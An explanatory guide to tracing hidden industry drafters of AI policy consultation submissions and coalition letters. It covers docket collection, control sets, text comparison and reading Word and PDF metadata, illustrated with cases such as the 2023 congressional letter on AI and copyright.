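# Detecting hidden industry authorship in AI policy submissions and coalition letters

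## Who writes a collective letter, and what can be traced

Governments making rules for artificial intelligence receive advice from outsiders, both solicited and unsolicited. A submission is a response to a formal government consultation, and a coalition letter is one letter to officials signed by several organisations or people. The signatories are the people and organisations whose names appear under the document. The drafter is whoever wrote all or most of the text, and may or may not be a signatory. Hidden authorship is the drafting of a document by a person or organisation that the document does not name as its drafter, such as a company, trade association, law firm or advocacy group.

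Journalists, researchers and agency staff who look for a hidden drafter work backwards from the document, using the data stored in the file, the wording, the arguments, the writing style and any record of who paid. How far back they can trace it depends a good deal on how such documents are produced.

### How a letter gets its signatures

ReImagine Appalachia's *Sign-On Letters 101* (2025) defines a sign-on letter as a written statement for or against something, to which groups or individuals add their names to show unity. In their published instructions for producing one, campaign groups are fairly candid about who does what.

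In Beyond Plastics' *How to Create an Organizational Sign On Letter*, one group writes a draft. It can then take edits from a few key partners, but this is optional because it can complicate and delay things. Everyone else gets a link to a PDF or a non-editable online copy, and a form where the person filling it in states whether they have permission to sign for the organisation. Groups have at least two weeks to decide and receive reminders. The organiser then puts its own name and those of any co-authors at the top, lists the other signatories alphabetically, converts the document to PDF and delivers it.

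Under this procedure most signatories never get to change a word. The digital-rights group EFF likewise advises organisers to write and sign the letter before publishing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) prefers to have collaborators work on a shared draft, because people who helped with a letter are more invested in it. An official who receives the finished PDF can't easily tell which procedure produced it.

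Signing can also be routine. CCD (2019), a standing coalition of US disability organisations, told its task forces that groups join to take part in its advocacy, and that for many the most important part is signing letters and comments. A campaign can also spread without any shared text. EFF suggests that organisations that cannot sign a coalition's statement should issue one in their own words.

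Writing for other people is an ordinary professional service. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, lists drafting testimony, comments and letters, and forming and managing coalitions, among one lawyer's services. Some organisers name the writers. Timm, Dadabots and colleagues did so in *Artists Using Generative AI*, on the sign-on form for a 2023 submission about copyright.

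### Consultations and the docket

A consultation is a government body's invitation to comment on a proposal or a set of questions by a deadline. In the United States, the main form is notice-and-comment rulemaking under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives). An agency that wants to make a rule must first publish a notice giving its legal authority and either the terms of the proposal or a description of the issues. It must then let interested persons submit written "data, views, or arguments", consider them, and include in the final rule a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Exceptions include general statements of policy and cases where the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure.

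The comment period usually runs for 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), and can be 180 days or more for a complex rule. The agency keeps a docket, the official file of the proceeding, with the notice and the submissions it drew. Courts expect more than a polite acknowledgement. As ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) explains, an agency whose rule ends up in court has to show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. (ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises federal agencies on procedure.)

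Agencies also open dockets for requests for information, where they ask questions without yet proposing a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found 13,698 comments in 40 AI dockets of both kinds at 10 federal agencies. They dropped very short comments, files without usable text, attached reports and the near-duplicates that mass campaigns produce, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses were the largest group, with 709. This filtering suited a study of what evidence commenters cite, but someone looking for hidden authorship would want to keep the near-duplicates.

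### Five roles that are easy to confuse

Press reports about an "industry letter" can mean any of several things. At least five roles are worth keeping apart:

- drafting: writing the text or most of it;
- editing: changing the text before it is final;
- circulating: asking others to sign;
- funding: paying for the coalition, the drafting or the campaign;
- agreeing: deciding to put one's name to the result.

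One company can do all five, or it can pay for a campaign without writing any of it. For example, a California state filing by OpenAI (2026) lists the company as the sponsor of a child-safety coalition, while Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, says it wrote the ballot measure that it and OpenAI jointly backed.

Accusations of ghost-writing tend to overlook whether the signatories agree with the text. A signatory may sincerely hold a view that someone else put into words. For example, the owner of a six-person software firm who has no lawyer and thinks a licensing rule would ruin her has good reason to sign a text from her trade association. Proof that the association wrote all of it would not show that she disagrees with any of it.

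Ghost-drafting is usually lawful. Section 553 does not require commenters to name the drafter. ACUS treats the organised submission of identical comments as a processing matter and not as a problem in itself. It distinguishes these from falsely attributed comments, which are submitted in the names of people who did not submit them. False attribution can lead to prosecution under state or federal law. A ghost-written letter is not falsely attributed in this sense if all its signatories consented, however little of it they wrote.

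### Why an official might care who wrote it

The main reason is that ten independent judgements carry more information than one judgement signed ten times. Some invented numbers show how much more.

Suppose an official wants to know whether an audit requirement is unworkable for small developers, and any organisation that investigates for itself gets the answer right 70% of the time. One report that the requirement is unworkable should multiply the official's odds on that conclusion by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If ten organisations investigate separately and all agree that it is unworkable, their reports should multiply the odds by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or roughly 4,800. If one organisation investigates and nine others sign its report without reading it, the factor is still only about 2.3.

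Real letters presumably fall somewhere in between, because at least some signatories read what they sign. Suppose each of the nine would sign a correct report 90% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time, since signing takes little effort. Each signature then multiplies the odds that the report is correct by 1.5, and the whole letter multiplies them by about 90. That is still useful evidence, though much weaker than a factor of 4,800. Even 90 is generous, because it assumes that the nine don't rely on one another or on facts that only the drafter supplied, and it ignores the organisations that declined to sign. On the same numbers, each refusal should divide the odds by four, but a coalition letter doesn't list refusals.

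A reasonable opposing view is that officials should judge an argument by its content, not its origin. US rulemaking law tends to support this view. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not base a final rule on the number of comments for and against it, and must reason from the record of comments, data and expert opinion. In a statement attached to ACUS's 2021 recommendation, ACUS senior fellow Randolph May warned against treating rulemaking as a plebiscite. If signatures don't count as votes, it matters less who collected them, and a sound cost estimate is sound whoever wrote it. Trying to identify drafters may also deter small groups from getting the help they need to take part.

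This seems right for anything an official can check, but it works less well for testimony. An official can't verify a claim such as "as small developers, we would have to close" from the letter alone, and has to rely on the signatories being in a position to know. ACUS similarly thinks false attribution can make a comment less informative, especially where the commenter claims first-hand knowledge or where identity is otherwise relevant. A hidden drafter who is not a small developer raises the same concern, though a milder one.

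The research that Tran and colleagues review does not settle whether agencies ignore the number of comments in practice. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Computer analyses of large volumes of comments have found weak associations at best between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Another study, of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

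### Evidence of concern about AI companies

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of corporate influence in five categories and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI policy. The list does not include hidden authorship as such. The closest entry is organising or using smaller firms and other organisations to oppose a policy.

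The 249 is not a rate. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the team had deliberately built from stories about capture, meaning the bending of regulation towards the industry it regulates. The other 75 were all Reuters stories from the months around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying turned up in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, which suggests how much the choice of articles matters. The coding also took judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 and none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs. Their study is decent evidence that researchers and reporters see a problem in AI policy, but it does not estimate how many coalition letters have a hidden drafter.

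### The ladder of claims

"Industry secretly wrote this letter" combines several claims that need different evidence. They are easier to test one at a time, starting with the weakest.

There are five kinds of relevant traces. File traces are the metadata stored with a file or filing, such as an author name, the software used and dates. Wording traces are passages that are the same or nearly the same in two documents. Content traces are the same demands, arguments or citations in different words. Style traces are small writing habits, which stylometry tries to measure by comparing writing styles statistically. Money traces are payments, contracts, and lobbying or campaign filings.

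| Rung | Claim | Traces that can bear on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two documents share text or traits | Wording, content, style, file | Chance, stock phrases, or quotation from the agency's own notice |
| 2 | They have a common source | Long shared passages, shared oddities of content, file | Who wrote the source; it may be a public template |
| 3 | A named person drafted the document | File, style | Whom the person was working for |
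| 4 | That person acted for a named firm | Money; sometimes a company name in the file | Whether the signatories were free to change or refuse the text |
| 5 | The firm controlled the coalition | Money, together with records of who made the decisions | Whether the signatories sincerely agreed anyway |

Shared text and a common source do not by themselves establish control, as a recent set of lawsuits shows. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted large identical passages in the complaints and explained that the states had coordinated and shared counsel. A text comparison would correctly identify a common source, but it would give no grounds for thinking that the lawyers, or any one state, controlled the other plaintiffs.

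Content traces can mislead in a similar way. Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of the 779 commenters in their self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. So if a coalition letter relies heavily on one company's publications, that is a reason to consider the company a candidate, meaning an organisation or person that may have drafted the letter. But people with no connection to a company also cite its papers.

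Text evidence supports claims only up to about the third rung, because wording and style can point towards a person but cannot show who was paying that person's salary. A payment record can link a firm to a coalition without showing who wrote the letter, so an investigator will generally need both kinds of evidence to say that a particular firm's employee drafted a particular document. Uncertainty also compounds with each rung. If the shared text is certain and each of the four further steps is 90% secure given the one below it, the claim that the firm controlled the coalition is about 66% secure.

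The same ladder applies when the suspected author is a rival or an advocacy group. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and other small groups critical of its move towards a for-profit structure, because it suspected that wealthy competitors were behind them. A lawyer for the company said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI seemed to have trouble believing that his colleagues simply cared about the issue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Several groups making the same criticism is a shared trait, which is the first rung. Showing that a competitor funded them would require evidence of payments, and even that would not show who wrote what the groups published.

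## Gathering the submissions and the texts to compare them with

An investigator looking for a hidden drafter needs three collections of text: the disputed documents, writing by each organisation that may have drafted them, and writing by organisations that probably didn't. All three should be assembled before any comparison begins. Carelessly collected texts still produce matches, and it is hard to tell afterwards which are meaningless.

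### Original files and filing data

Researchers should download each document from the government's own site, because a copy on a campaign's website may not be the version that officials received. A scan of a printout loses the original file's metadata and adds misread characters. Researchers should keep an untouched copy of every file and note its source and download date.

Most US submissions are on Regulations.gov, the federal comment website. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the site, a comment's tracking number and the dates on which the agency received and posted it are always public. Each agency decides whether to show the submitter's name and organisation, and can change that setting at any time, so it is safer to save those fields on the first visit. Email and street addresses are never public. The date of receipt is more useful than the posting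 date, which depends on when agency staff approved the comment.

Attachments are easy to miss because the site's data interface omits them unless the user requests them. The text field for comments filed through it holds only 5,000 characters, so a longer letter has to be attached.

A submitter's name can be a lead even when the submitter doesn't disclose an employer. In 2016 a man who didn't disclose his gave the US offshore-energy regulator USB drives holding hundreds of thousands of comments on an oil and gas leasing programme. According to *Chapter 2 Public Pressure*, part of a study of mass commenting, the comments resembled press releases from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association. The man also had links to campaigns by two groups whose websites the association pays for. This evidence makes the association an obvious candidate for having written the comments, but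 doesn't prove that it did.

### Listing candidates before looking at matches

The investigator should next write a dated list of candidates, before searching for matches. Suppose a test wrongly flags an uninvolved organisation 5% of the time. With one candidate, that risk may be tolerable for a first look. With 20 uninvolved candidates, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, if the errors are independent. An investigator who searches 20 organisations' texts and names a suspect only after finding a match faces the 64% risk, but will be tempted to report the 5%.

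Reasonable candidates include the lead signatory, trade associations that several signatories belong to, companies that would gain from the letter's demands, the law firms that work for them, and advocacy groups. In one campaign over a fishing rule, *Chapter 2 Public Pressure* found smaller organisations using almost the same language as the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large nonprofit, without identifying themselves as part of its campaign.

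A fixed list of candidate drafters will miss any that nobody thought of. *Chapter 2 Public Pressure* used a growing list instead. It linked over 40 million comments to organisations by searching the comments for organisations' names, checking a sample by hand, adding any new names and searching again. This seems clearly better than a fixed list for mapping who takes part in rulemaking. For an accusation of hidden authorship, a compromise is to allow late additions, log the reason for each one, and test each new candidate on documents that were not used to find it.

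### Reference texts and a control set

For each candidate, the investigator collects reference texts, meaning documents of known authorship, such as the candidate's submissions to other dockets, testimony, blog posts and press releases. Dockets alone often won't supply enough text. The 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues kept from AI dockets came from 1,799 commenters, or about 1.5 comments each. Searches also have to allow for different names, since the same company may file as Google LLC, Google Inc. or DeepMind.

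Leaked or published templates are especially valuable because their authors meant others to copy them. They sometimes turn up in the docket itself. Shell's template letter supporting Arctic drilling had a blank for the name of a company or group, and *Chapter 2 Public Pressure* found that several elected officials had used it.

The "known" author of a reference text may not have written it. Outside lawyers may have written a company's submission, and a match with it would then point to the law firm as much as to the company. Each reference text therefore needs a note on the evidence for who wrote it. It also needs a date, because a candidate's blog post that appeared after the coalition letter may have borrowed from the letter.

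The control set consists of similar documents from organisations with no known link to the candidates. It shows how much two submissions resemble each other when different people wrote them. Good controls respond to the same notice, have about the same length and purpose, and take the same side, since two opponents of a licensing rule will share arguments and sources even if they have never been in contact.

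The number of controls also matters. Even if none of $n$ controls resembles a candidate's texts as closely as the disputed letter does, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the usual 95% upper bound). That is 10% for 30 controls and 1% for 300.

Some control documents will have links that nobody knows about. If the same drafter secretly helped with one, the ordinary level of resemblance will look higher than it is. The investigator will then miss some real cases, but this shouldn't lead to more false accusations.

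### What to strip out

Submissions to one docket share text because they answer the same notice. *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, from the same study of mass commenting, therefore first deletes from every comment any 10-word phrase that also appears in the proposed rule, its preamble or the call for comments. In that study, a 10-word phrase repeated across more than a few comments always came from either the proposed policy or a campaign's form letter.

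That rule of thumb probably won't apply unchanged to AI policy letters by lawyers and policy staff, who have more public text to quote. The list of deletions should also include statutes, executive orders and standard definitions, such as a law's definition of an "AI system". Two letters that quote the same definition accurately will match word for word in that passage, whoever wrote them.

Tran and colleagues cleaned their comments in order to count words, but most of their rules suit authorship work too. They removed:

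- the agency's questions, which many commenters restate before answering;
- required disclosure statements;
- submission details and the notice's title at the top of the document;
- signature blocks and lists of signatories;
- links, footnotes and reference lists.

Letter boilerplate, such as thanks for the opportunity to comment, needs its own rule. One option that requires little judgment is to delete any phrase that appears in several of the control documents.

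Everything deleted should go into a separate file, because some of it, such as reference lists and page headers and footers, is evidence. When processing responses to an EU consultation, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, removed any line that appeared on more than 60% of a document's pages, which is sensible for extracting topics. But in a batch of handwritten comments from payday-loan customers, *Chapter 2 Public Pressure* detected shared text mainly in the printed headers and footers, and the comments did belong to one lender's campaign. A cautious investigator would run the comparison with and without the deleted text and report whether the result changes.

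### Adapting the "Honest Brokers" collection

To collect AI submissions for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for eight terms such as "Large Language Model" and got 208 results. From these they kept the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. An authorship study could include dockets without a response, since a company may ghost-write letters to those too.

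For 146 comments that were not public, they filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records.

Their largest cut removed 10,452 comments of under two pages, or 76% of the 13,698 they had collected. Individuals had sent 8,327 of them. The other 2,125 were mostly about a paragraph long (median 113 words). This cut would be a serious loss in an authorship study, because a small company that puts its name to a one-page template is the sort of signatory an investigator wants to find.

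The remaining filters removed another 582 comments, including near-duplicates within each docket. In one such pair, a skilled artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small animation business opened with different biographies, then made nearly the same complaint about AI companies and copyright. An authorship study should also look for such pairs across dockets, since a drafter can reuse a text months later at another agency.

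They also dropped every attachment after the first. They looked through the 165 submissions with several attachments and found that the extras were mostly supplementary material or the same comment in another file type. Those duplicate comments could be the most useful files in the docket, because a Word file submitted with its PDF may still contain an author name that the PDF has lost.

Another risk is that the filters remove every comment from some dockets. A statistical model in the study covers all 2,664 remaining comments but only 26 dockets, so the other 14 apparently had none left.

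### Shared references as a clue

A drafter who supplies the argument will often supply the footnotes too, so a shared reference list might identify the drafter. Tran and colleagues' findings on citation help show whether it can, though that was not their aim.

A self-citation here means a comment citing its own organisation's website or a paper by one of the organisation's researchers. Self-citation was common, but 38 commenters, the top 5%, produced 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. These commenters included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. The differences between types of commenter were not statistically reliable, so heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations rather than of industry as a whole.

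Running the same check against each candidate instead of the commenter counts how often a coalition letter cites that candidate's work. A high count is more interesting if the candidate habitually cites itself, and without that habit a low count means little.

Trade associations' comments also contained about 1.7 times as many citations as business comments of equal length, including 3.3 times as many legal citations and 2.3 times as many citations of government sources. There was no significant difference for research articles. If a letter signed by several start-ups cites many statutes and agency guidance documents, that might be a reason to put their trade association on the candidate list. It is a weak reason, because these are group averages and some start-ups have lawyers who could have written such a letter.

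The main objection to using shared references is that people on the same side read the same things. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and co-authors on US congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of the cited scientific papers were cited by both political sides. If AI policy is similarly divided, two allied groups could have very similar reference lists without sharing a drafter.

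The rarity of shared references is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose a drafter would carry over a given reference from its own earlier work 60% of the time. If 30% of same-side controls cite that reference anyway, finding it in the letter doubles the odds that the candidate was the drafter. If only 1% of them cite it, the odds go up 60-fold. Finding two rare references doesn't justify multiplying by 60 twice, because both might come from one report's bibliography.

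Shared mistakes, such as the same wrong page number or broken link, are even stronger evidence. But the signatories could have copied the footnote from something the candidate had published. We can rule this out only if the candidate's text was not yet public when the signatories filed.

A shared reference list is a useful clue but rarely enough to identify the drafter. A person also has to check each match against the original documents, because software can get the links wrong. On hand-labelled comments, about a fifth of the links that Tran and colleagues' software extracted were wrong, and it missed nearly as large a share of the real links.

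### Gaps in the record

Even a careful search of Regulations.gov is incomplete. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) needed 16 federal systems to collect 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. Only about 71% of the comments were usable after text processing, because some records were unreachable and some PDFs unreadable. The share was more than 95% at NTIA, the telecommunications agency that has consulted on open AI models, but only 43% at NIST, the standards agency that publishes the government's AI risk framework. A search that finds no copied text in a NIST docket may therefore have missed copies in the unreadable files.

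Garbled text can also create false matches if the same misreadings recur across documents. Bertaglia and colleagues excluded pages where fewer than 15% of the words were distinct, a sign of failed text recognition, and flagged any document that lost more than two pages in cleaning. An authorship study can use the same checks to decide which pages to retype by hand.

Duplicates may be missing from the public record. The agency side of the federal system has a tool for detecting near-duplicates, according to GSA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) that some agencies post one example with a count and keep the rest elsewhere, and that practice varies even within a single agency. An investigator may need the names on the unposted copies, so it is worth asking the agency for them.

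US law doesn't require commenters to identify themselves, and agencies don't have to check the names they get. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO surveyed people whose email addresses were attached to comments at 10 agencies. Between 5% and 30% of them, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment. Aaronson and Moreno's *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that 81 of the 241 individual commenters in NTIA's consultation on open AI models were anonymous. Researchers can't trace an anonymous filing through the submitter's employer, but they can still include its text in the comparison.

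Other governments vary in how many submissions they publish. Aaronson and Moreno report that Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI and published 447, while Canada does not publish comments, for privacy reasons.

The European Commission posts responses on its "Have Your Say" portal, with each respondent's organisation, type, country and company size. Company size could help test a claim to speak for small firms. But most responses have no file to examine. Bertaglia and colleagues collected 4,325 responses on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, and only 338 had PDF attachments. After removing appended academic papers and annexes, they had 259 documents.

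Access is patchier in the UK, where government departments usually publish their own summary of a consultation, often without the full submissions. An investigator may have to request these under the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for personal data and commercial interests, or collect the copies that respondents post on their own websites. Parliamentary committees generally publish the written evidence they accept, so they are a good source of reference texts for British candidates.

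## Reading the metadata in document files

Once an investigator has the original file, its metadata is the quickest trace to check. It is also one of the few that can contain a person's name, which is the third rung of the ladder of claims.

### What the files store

A modern Word file is a compressed folder of smaller files, some of which hold the properties that Word shows in its File menu. A PDF keeps similar values in a document information dictionary, a metadata stream, or both. Software fills in most of these values automatically from an account name, the software installation or the computer's clock, so they describe the computer more directly than the writer.

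| Value | Usual origin | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Author | User name on the computer where the Word file began; a PDF usually copies it from there | Someone reused an old document, or an assistant typed up the text |
| Last editor (Word) | User name on the computer that last saved the file | That person may only have fixed the formatting |
| Company (Word) | Organisation name in that computer's Office installation, or in a template | It can stay in the file after the file changes hands |
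| Title | Typed by hand, or left over from an earlier document | It may describe a different letter |
| Software | The program that made the original and the one that made the PDF | An agency's website may have converted the file |
| Dates | The computer's clock | A PDF's creation date is usually the date of conversion |
| Tracked changes and comments (Word) | User name and time for each edit made with tracking on | Most people remove them before sending |
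| Data inside images | The original picture file, sometimes with a folder path that includes a user name | The picture may be someone else's |

*Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) gives the metadata of a Czech PDF collected from a security agency's website. The author field contains a surname in lower case, the title is "Ministry of Defence" in Czech, and the software is Microsoft Word 2010. The creation date is 4 April 2019, but the file name includes the date 2-10-2018. The creation date therefore probably records an export to PDF, and the letter may be months older.

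Current versions of Word keep a count of revisions and the total editing time, but not a full history. Older versions also kept a log of who had recently saved the file. In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq as a Word file, and the researcher Richard M. Smith used its log to identify the authors and their government jobs.

### Inspecting a file

1. Record the hash of the untouched original, a short code computed from the contents, which will differ if anyone later alters the file. Do everything else on a second copy, because saving a Word file overwrites the last editor and the modification date.
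2. Open the properties. They are under File, then Info, in Word, and under File, then Properties, in most PDF readers.
3. Run ExifTool, a free program that lists many more fields than these menus do. Ignore entries such as "file access date", which describe the investigator's own copy.
4. In a Word file, turn on the display of all markup and look for comments, tracked changes and hidden text. Then unpack the compressed folder and search it for names.
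5. In a PDF, look for annotations, attached files and image data, and for the remains of deleted metadata.
6. Repeat the checks on a few dozen unrelated submissions from the same docket. If they share a value with the disputed file, the agency's system probably put it there.
7. Collect the copies that signatories posted on their own sites. One may have kept fields that another lost.
8. Ask the person named in the file, and several signatories, what that person did.

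The fifth step is worthwhile because people often delete metadata incompletely. Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that ExifTool's delete command removes only the pointer to the metadata and leaves the metadata in the file. They recovered all of it from 1,237 PDFs cleaned this way.

The sixth step is the most likely to prevent an embarrassing mistake. If 30 unrelated submissions all list the same software and have creation dates within minutes of posting, the agency's website made those PDFs, and any author fields may contain a clerk's name.

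### The 2023 letter on AI and copyright

The best-known AI case began with an author field. On 11 September 2023, a coalition sent members of both houses of Congress a letter opposing new copyright restrictions on generative AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a signatory, posted the text and a PDF as *Generative AI and Copyright* (2023). The letter argues that courts can apply existing copyright law to AI, and that requiring developers to get permission for training material would obstruct the technology and burden new entrants.

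Eleven organisations, including the American Library Association, Creative Commons and EFF, signed the letter, along with 12 individuals, six of them law professors. The letter describes the signatories as "public interest organizations, creators, academics, and others" and does not name a drafter.

Six weeks later, on 23 October, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *The fingerprints on a letter to Congress about AI* that the author field of a publicly posted PDF of the letter read "SDamle". Sy Damle is a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins and a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office. He had not signed the letter and did not reply to Politico's questions. Three signatories confirmed that he was involved in drafting and circulating it, according to Law360's *The Latham Atty Reportedly Behind AI Letter To Congress*.

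Damle had clients with a direct interest in the subject. He was on the team defending OpenAI against a copyright suit by the comedian Sarah Silverman and others, and Politico reported that he also worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both companies denied any part in drafting or commissioning the letter. Signatories told Politico that they agreed with its contents.

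"SDamle" looks like an office account name, which Word fills in automatically and PDF conversion preserves. On its own, it shows only that the file probably began on Damle's account. He might have written the letter, tidied up someone else's draft, or supplied an old document that another person typed over. The three signatories' accounts rule out the last possibility and make a minor clerical role unlikely. Together with the metadata field, they are good evidence that a named person helped draft the letter, which is most of what the third rung requires, but they don't show how much of the text he wrote.

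The fourth rung is whether Damle was acting for a client, and the evidence for that is thin. A lawyer with several clients may be working for any of them, or for none. Damle had also given his own view in May 2023, when he told a House subcommittee that training AI models "will generally fall within the established bounds of fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Someone who holds that view might well help to write such a letter unpaid. But the view also matched his clients' interests, so the testimony isn't evidence against a client's involvement either.

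The companies' denials are some evidence, though weaker than a sworn statement or billing records would be. They cover only drafting and commissioning, so they would be true even if a company had seen the letter in advance. But nobody has published a payment record, an instruction or an email that contradicts them. It is fair to say that a lawyer for OpenAI helped to draft the letter, but not that OpenAI wrote it.

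None of this suggests that the signatories were insincere. The Foundation for American Innovation's executive director announced on the day that he had signed "a coalition letter", so he does not seem to have been hiding his part in it. But members of Congress did not know that one of the drafters was defending an AI company in court on the same question. They could reasonably have wanted to know that, even if every signatory believed what the letter said.

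### Mississippi's letter to Google

In the Mississippi case, the metadata only raised suspicion, and the proof came from emails. Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, had sent Google a ten-page letter of accusations as a Word file. *Google sues to block state AG Jim Hood's probe* (Parloff, 2014) reports that the file's properties showed it came from the computer of a lawyer at Jenner & Block. That firm worked for the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade association. Google had suspected since at least November 2013 that the MPAA was helping Hood.

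The suspicion was reasonable, but the field could not show which words the lawyer had written or for which client. The answer came in December 2014 in a New York Times report based on two sets of emails. Governing's *Detractors of Google Take Fight to the States* reports that the newspaper obtained one set through open records requests and that hackers had stolen the other from Sony Pictures.

The newspaper used the records to mark who had written each part of the letter. According to Techdirt's *Attorney General Downplays Ties To MPAA*, the markup showed that Hood's office had written the introduction and changed a few words, and that the association's lawyers had written the rest. This is far stronger evidence than an author field because it identifies who wrote particular passages.

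Later evidence came from Google's lawsuit against Hood. In a court filing, Google (2016) said that the association and its lawyers had also helped draft a 79-page subpoena that Hood served on the company. The filing is one side's argument, but it cites sworn testimony from Brian Cohen, a former MPAA official, who said that his messages to Hood came out of "group collaboration" between the association, some of the studios and others.

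Hood said that the association had "no major influence on my decision-making" and that content creators occasionally gave him reports and advice. This is consistent with the emails, since a prosecutor may adopt someone else's draft because he already agrees with it. He also said that he wasn't sure which lawyers the association employed, which is odder because its lawyers had written most of his letter.

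Open records requests worked in Mississippi because the drafts had passed through a public office. They can't uncover drafts that circulated only among private groups, as drafts of the 2023 letter may have. They are most promising when some of the signatories are officials.

Asking a signatory can sometimes reveal who drafted a document. In February 2025, 18 California legislators signed a public comment criticising the state privacy agency's AI regulations. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reported that the lead signatory, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it. The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role.

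### The chemicals bill and the company field

A 2015 US Senate dispute shows how easily people read too much into a metadata property. Senators Tom Udall and David Vitter had proposed a bill to update chemical regulation. Udall's office circulated a draft as a Word file, and Hearst Newspapers found that its "company" field contained the name of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobbying group. Senator Barbara Boxer, who opposed the bill and had introduced a competing one, concluded in *Senator Boxer's Statement for Press Conference on Udall-Vitter TSCA Bill* that the industry had generated the Udall-Vitter bill.

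Udall's communications director said the document had begun in the senator's office, which shared it with interested groups, and that someone at the council had saved a copy and sent it back, according to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum. Claims Journal's *Chemical Regulation Overhaul Bill Faces Opposition in Senate* (2015) reports that Udall's staff also said environmental groups had suggested edits. A spokeswoman for the council said anyone could have typed the council's name into the field, according to Michigan Public (2015), citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

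Opponents replied that their copies had the same authoring information. This match doesn't help decide between the two accounts, although The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?* treats it as a point against Udall's. Boxer's office had received its draft by email from Udall. If he sent everyone the same file, every copy would carry the council's name, whether the council had written the bill or only returned an edited version.

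Better tests were available. Udall's office could have produced an earlier draft with different properties. Reporters could have compared the file's creation date with the date the office first circulated the text. They could also have tested the claimed sequence by creating a file in the same version of Word on one computer, saving it on another, and checking whether the company field changed. Without such a test, the field shows only that the file or its template had probably been on a council computer at some point. The council could have written the whole bill, a paragraph of it, or nothing.

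The California attorney general's office was preparing a letter about file-sharing software, and the draft's file listed "stevensonv" as its author or editor. Wired News (2004) linked this to Vans Stevenson, a senior vice president of the MPAA, and said the metadata indicated that he had "either drafted or reviewed" the document. That wording was suitably cautious, because such a field can't establish much more without other evidence.

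### A lobbyist's name on a public comment

The closest parallel to an AI submission with a hidden drafter comes from oil and gas. In January 2022 the American Exploration and Production Council, a trade association, sent the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a comment opposing proposed limits on methane emissions. The PDF's metadata lists Aaron Szabo as the author, but the letter does not mention him. ProPublica reported that by 2026 he was the EPA official in charge of loosening those rules.

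When the association filed the comment, Szabo was registered as a lobbyist for Ovintiv, one of its member companies. His name in the author field might mean that Ovintiv lent him to the association, that the association hired him separately, or that he sent in a draft that others rewrote. ProPublica says he helped draft the letter, which is the most likely explanation. The author field doesn't show who paid him for the work.

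The case also shows why old files are worth keeping. Nobody had much reason to care about this field in 2022, but it became important when its subject took office, and reporters could still read it because the file and its metadata had survived.

### Missing and altered fields

Metadata fields can change after publication. A group of Democratic senators posted a report accusing critics of the EPA of serving the fossil-fuel industry, and its metadata listed a lawyer from the environmental group EarthJustice as author. After a reporter asked about this, a new version appeared with a Senate staff member as author, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Dem Report Attacking EPA Critics Traced to Green Pressure Group*. The new file's creation date was two days after the report first went online. A creation date later than publication is a sign that someone has remade the file, so investigators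 should routinely check for it. The Free Beacon acknowledged that even the original author field left the lawyer's role unclear.

Mediaite's *Federal Agency Scrubs Metadata* describes a similar case, in which the US government's personnel office removed the metadata from memos to federal employees. Readers had noticed outside authors in the file properties, some with ties to the conservative policy plan Project 2025. In both cases, the story depended on someone having saved the first version.

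Most missing metadata fields have ordinary causes. An organiser may paste the draft into a new document, which doesn't carry over the original author's name. A signatory may print and scan the letter, an agency's website may convert it, or a law firm's email system may routinely strip metadata from every attachment. A careful drafter may also delete the fields on purpose, but an empty field looks much the same either way.

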